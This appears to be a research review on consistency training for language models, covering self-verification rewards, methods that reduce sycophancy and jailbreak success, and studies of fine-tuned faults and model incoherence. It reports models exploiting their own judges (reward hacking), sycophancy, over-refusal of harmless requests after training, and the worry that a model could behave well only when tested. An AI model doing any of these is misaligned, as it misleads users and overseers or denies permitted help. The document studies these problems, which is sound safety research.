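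All of these runs trained on the benchmarks themselves, which contain 30 to 500 problems. He et al. found that training on up to 128 problems does not collapse even without a repair. The comparison therefore measures protection against wrong answers to individual questions and provides little evidence about collapse when training on thousands of questions.

A small set of problems with known answers protects against this failure more directly. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also near its peak at that point. This method preserves the early gains but does not make longer training possible.

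The remaining option is to check each answer instead of counting how often it appears. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The model judged its own solutions, and these judgments served as the reward. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging errors, but its accuracy then recovered while the share of solved puzzles continued to rise.

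An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of two checking prompts. He and colleagues call self-checking an external reward, though the model still did the checking. A short program could check Countdown answers without error, as a proof checker can for formal mathematics, and its accuracy would not fall as the model changed. The team trained on 4,000 puzzles, far more than the number at which voting collapsed on DAPO, but they compared self-checking only with an entropy reward and with correct answers, not with a majority vote.

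## Training for stable answers, and the errors it can fix in place

A majority-vote reward usually compares several of a model's answers to the same prompt. Other methods train the model to give the same answer to different versions of a question, such as a reworded one or one with a misleading hint. Researchers can train against one kind of hint and test on others, which is an unusually direct way to test whether consistency carries over.

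### The model's own answer as the target

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. In one example, the model reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt hinted at a different answer, the model argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Its reasoning almost never mentioned such hints.

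In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a plain question. A program then adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and fine-tunes the model to give its original response to the new prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with the model's original responses as pseudo-labels. The method therefore needs no answer key.

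Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

They trained on 10,000 such pairs and on 10,000 of the model's own responses to ordinary instructions, which helped preserve its ability to follow instructions. They trained control models on a similar amount of GPT-3.5's own text without any cues.

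### Cues that training did not use

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For the "Are you sure?" and response-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer. None of the questions came from datasets used in training.

| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
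| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples but a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer already in the chat | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading examples of bets that turned out as the odds favoured | 34 | 33 | 25 |
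| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the untrained cues fell by 37%. Part of the 37% reduction came from fine-tuning the model on its own text, since the control's average also fell. Compared with the control, the reduction on untrained cues was 29%.

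Chua and colleagues found no clear pattern in which cues lost the most influence after training. Training on varied wordings helped, since 64 wordings of the user's suggestion reduced bias from untrained cues by 37%, while a single wording reduced it by 20%. Training hardly changed the influence of response order, perhaps because that cue contains no text for the model to ignore.

Training GPT-3.5 to ignore one kind of hint helped it with many other hints, but did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions. The entropy of GPT-3.5's answers across the versions was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4's answers had an entropy of 0.76 bits, so greater consistency was possible.

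On plain questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%. There is no reason to expect the method to improve accuracy there, because its targets are the model's existing answers. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, more than a third of those targets were wrong. Some of the user's random suggestions would have been correct where the model's original answer was wrong, and training taught the model to reject them.

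The benefit appears when a prompt contains a misleading cue. On MMLU, the share of responses that argued coherently for a wrong answer favoured by the prompt fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. Human graders can easily miss such errors, so a method that does not depend on their judgment has an advantage. However, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake.

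### Matching responses or internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word fragment. Activation consistency training makes the activations for a prompt with a cue resemble those for the plain prompt. Its loss is

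ℓ = average over t and l of ‖hₜₗ(cued prompt) − h⁰ₜₗ(plain prompt)‖²

where t is the position in the prompt, l is the layer, h is the trained model's activations and h⁰ is the original model's. Training on every position made the model unstable, so Irpan and colleagues used only the text that both prompts share at the end.

They first tested the idea without training. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed a prompt with a cue. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

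They then trained five models with each method. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its MMLU accuracy without cues.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9, 61.0 | 61.7, 61.6 | 64.0, 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4, 76.9 | 80.0, 78.7 | 82.4, 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1, 65.9 | 74.0, 66.0 | 73.3, 66.5 |
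| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8, 81.4 | 79.5, 82.3 | 80.1, 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, 90.3 | 89.2, 89.1 | 86.7, 87.8 |

Both methods reduced sycophancy by about 10 points or more in the Gemma models, mostly without lowering general accuracy. Gemini, which was already hard to sway, improved little and became slightly less accurate. The test questions were new but used the same kind of cue as in training, so these results show transfer only to new content.

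Both methods reduced sycophancy, but neither produced the consistency the other trained for. In Gemma 3 4B, training on responses moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training on activations did little to make the model more likely to repeat its response to the plain prompt.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get a model to answer it. On one test set, training on responses reduced the jailbreaks' success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while training on activations reduced it only to 52.2%. But after training on responses, Gemini answered only 73.1% of one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1%. The training targets were all refusals, and the researchers had left out the harmless examples that developers usually include to keep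 models from refusing too often.

### Training on reworded questions

Chua and colleagues' method did not carry over to paraphrases, but a model can train on paraphrases directly. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, start with a question whose correct answer is known. A language model rewrites the question several times, for example by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure. The same model answers each version and shortens the answers to one or two words. For each version, it then chooses the best answer from a list that also includes the known correct one. A smaller model trains on the resulting questions and answers.

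The consistency score is the average similarity between pairs of answers. If three of four answers match and the fourth contradicts them, three of the six pairs match, so the score is 0.5. Raj and colleagues report that fine-tuning made small Llama models more than twice as consistent, and that the models also gave consistent answers on datasets not used in training.

This differs from training a model to agree with itself, because the data came from a more capable model, such as GPT-4, and the correct answer was always among the options. The smaller models may have become more consistent by learning more correct answers. Testing this requires comparing them with a model trained on the same answers without the rewordings.

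*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) makes a similar comparison with models that control robots. In one test, rewording an instruction lowered a model's score by 10.4 points. Training on correct actions paired with reworded instructions eliminated this drop and reduced the drop on new rewordings from 8.0 points to 2.0. After the same amount of training on the original wording, the drops were still 10.0 and 7.2 points. Adding a penalty for predictions that differed between wordings didn't measurably improve the results. Varying the wording of the training data may therefore be enough when the correct answers are known.

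### When the plain answer is the problem

If training a model on its responses to plain prompts succeeds completely, it will show a fault on prompts with cues as often as it did on plain prompts before training. If the fault originally appeared in 10% of responses to plain prompts and 40% of responses to cued prompts, training reduces the cued rate to 10%. If it appeared in 40% of plain responses and 10% of cued ones, training raises the cued rate to 40%. If the model made a mistake on every plain prompt, it will also make that mistake on every cued version.

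Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this in the jailbreak experiments, they trained only on harmful requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. This filter requires judging which responses are good, but no one has to write better ones.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests what happens when the model already has a fault. Africa and Mani took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned a fault into each. To produce sycophancy, they used examples in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then tested the models with users who proposed wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

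The other faults were reward hacking, emergent misalignment and reliance on misleading patterns. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, which here included risky financial advice. One misleading pattern was that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" tended to have certain ratings in training but not in the tests.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues compared. For each fault, the table shows the share of runs under any of the seven methods in which it became less common, then the average percentage-point change in its rate under those two methods.

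| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues' results. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts were usually not sycophantic, whereas their own models were already sycophantic, often even on plain prompts. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because their example of a plain prompt just asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. A model trained only to confirm answers might still respond as if the user had proposed one, but the example does not show this.

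On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

### How much of the effect comes from consistency

Some of the seven methods have little to do with agreement between answers. In one, the model writes a single response, scores it, and trains on both the response and the score. In another, the model revises a draft. A third is closer to a consistency check, since it keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.

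As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on one of their own responses per prompt, without scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Selecting the response in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own text weakens unstable faults, and that selection or revision strengthens sycophancy.

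Selection with a separate reward model also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, so the increase is not specific to methods that reward agreement. The two methods in the table are more relevant to consistency because they directly train a model to respond similarly to related prompts.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The KL divergence between the training responses of a small and a large Llama model was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, since differences between two models do not show how much one model's behaviour changes with the prompt.

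Consistency training also made models more compliant with harmful requests, though it did not target this behaviour. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Models without a settled disposition

Models with deliberately trained faults may themselves be too inconsistent to represent a model with a stable bad habit. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. The questions were clear and either had an obviously desirable answer or concerned something important, so that a coherent model would have little reason to vary its position. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted each set of answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The incoherence score is the entropy of the groups,

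H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The quantity e^H can be read as the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions. This is a form of sample agreement that ignores harmless differences in wording.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Narrow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 increased the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85, which multiplies the effective number of positions by about 1.1 to 2.3. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on innocuous facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", so it had not simply adopted a consistent Hitler persona.

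Graham and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding longer reasoning to the training examples lowered the entropy by 0.16 to 0.33, but the models remained much less consistent than ordinary chat models. Rewriting academic answers in the tone of an assistant had no noticeable effect. Mixing unrelated, harmless data into the training set restored consistency to its original level in models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics.

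The mixed-data result is promising, but it comes from a few trials on models with one kind of slant. A version of the Hitler model trained mostly on ordinary responses gave Hitler-related ones only after a trigger, but it still confused itself with the user when the trigger was present.

A model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time could have a stable tendency to cause harm in certain situations or switch randomly between incompatible roles. Repeated sampling helps distinguish these cases, which counting harmful answers cannot do. A model that contradicts itself is poor evidence about how a model with settled harmful aims would behave.

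Graham and colleagues found severe incoherence in models with reward hacking and emergent misalignment, two of the faults that consistency training reduced in Africa and Mani's study. The training may have reduced these faults because they were already unstable. If so, it might not remove a reward-hacking habit that a model had thoroughly learned. However, the two studies used different starting models, and neither measured incoherence before and after consistency training.

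Consistent answers indicate a settled disposition only in the situations researchers have tested, and that disposition may be bad. They are weaker evidence once a developer has trained the model to be consistent, because it can learn to describe itself the same way every time without behaving as it describes.

### Where answers should differ

Pres and colleagues recommend an anchor, either a second objective or a limit on drift from the original model, to prevent empty answers. They do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent. An anchor is better at preventing empty answers than at removing existing faults. Limiting drift also preserves the original model's sycophancy, and a second objective helps only if it penalizes the fault. Africa and Mani recommend removing faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards. Their results with instruction-tuned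 Llama models support removing faults first, at least for sycophancy.

Pres and colleagues also discuss the objection that a model under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere may form a stable representation of itself. Such a model might recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that models which describe their own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee and might report a deceptive intention. They still consider tests for deception essential, and offer no experiment to settle the question.

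As with Dragonevskiy's penalty on differences between phrasings, the developer has to decide which differences between prompts should not matter. Raj and colleagues' data include questions that look alike but have different answers. *The Simpsons* first appeared as a series of short cartoons in April 1987 and as a half-hour show in December 1989. If a program wrongly labeled the questions about these two dates as paraphrases, training the model to give them the same answer would make at least one answer wrong.

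Pres and colleagues therefore allow answers to vary with features such as a requested style or a user's chosen values. Answers to different users should agree on the relevant content except where differences in the users' values call for different answers.

The developer faces the same decision with hints. In one of Irpan and colleagues' example prompts, the question "What is 2 + 2?" comes with a statement that a maths expert usually answers B, which is 5. The model should clearly ignore the expert here. But when a model cannot answer a question reliably, an expert's opinion is useful evidence, and training the model to answer as if it had not seen that opinion would make it less accurate.
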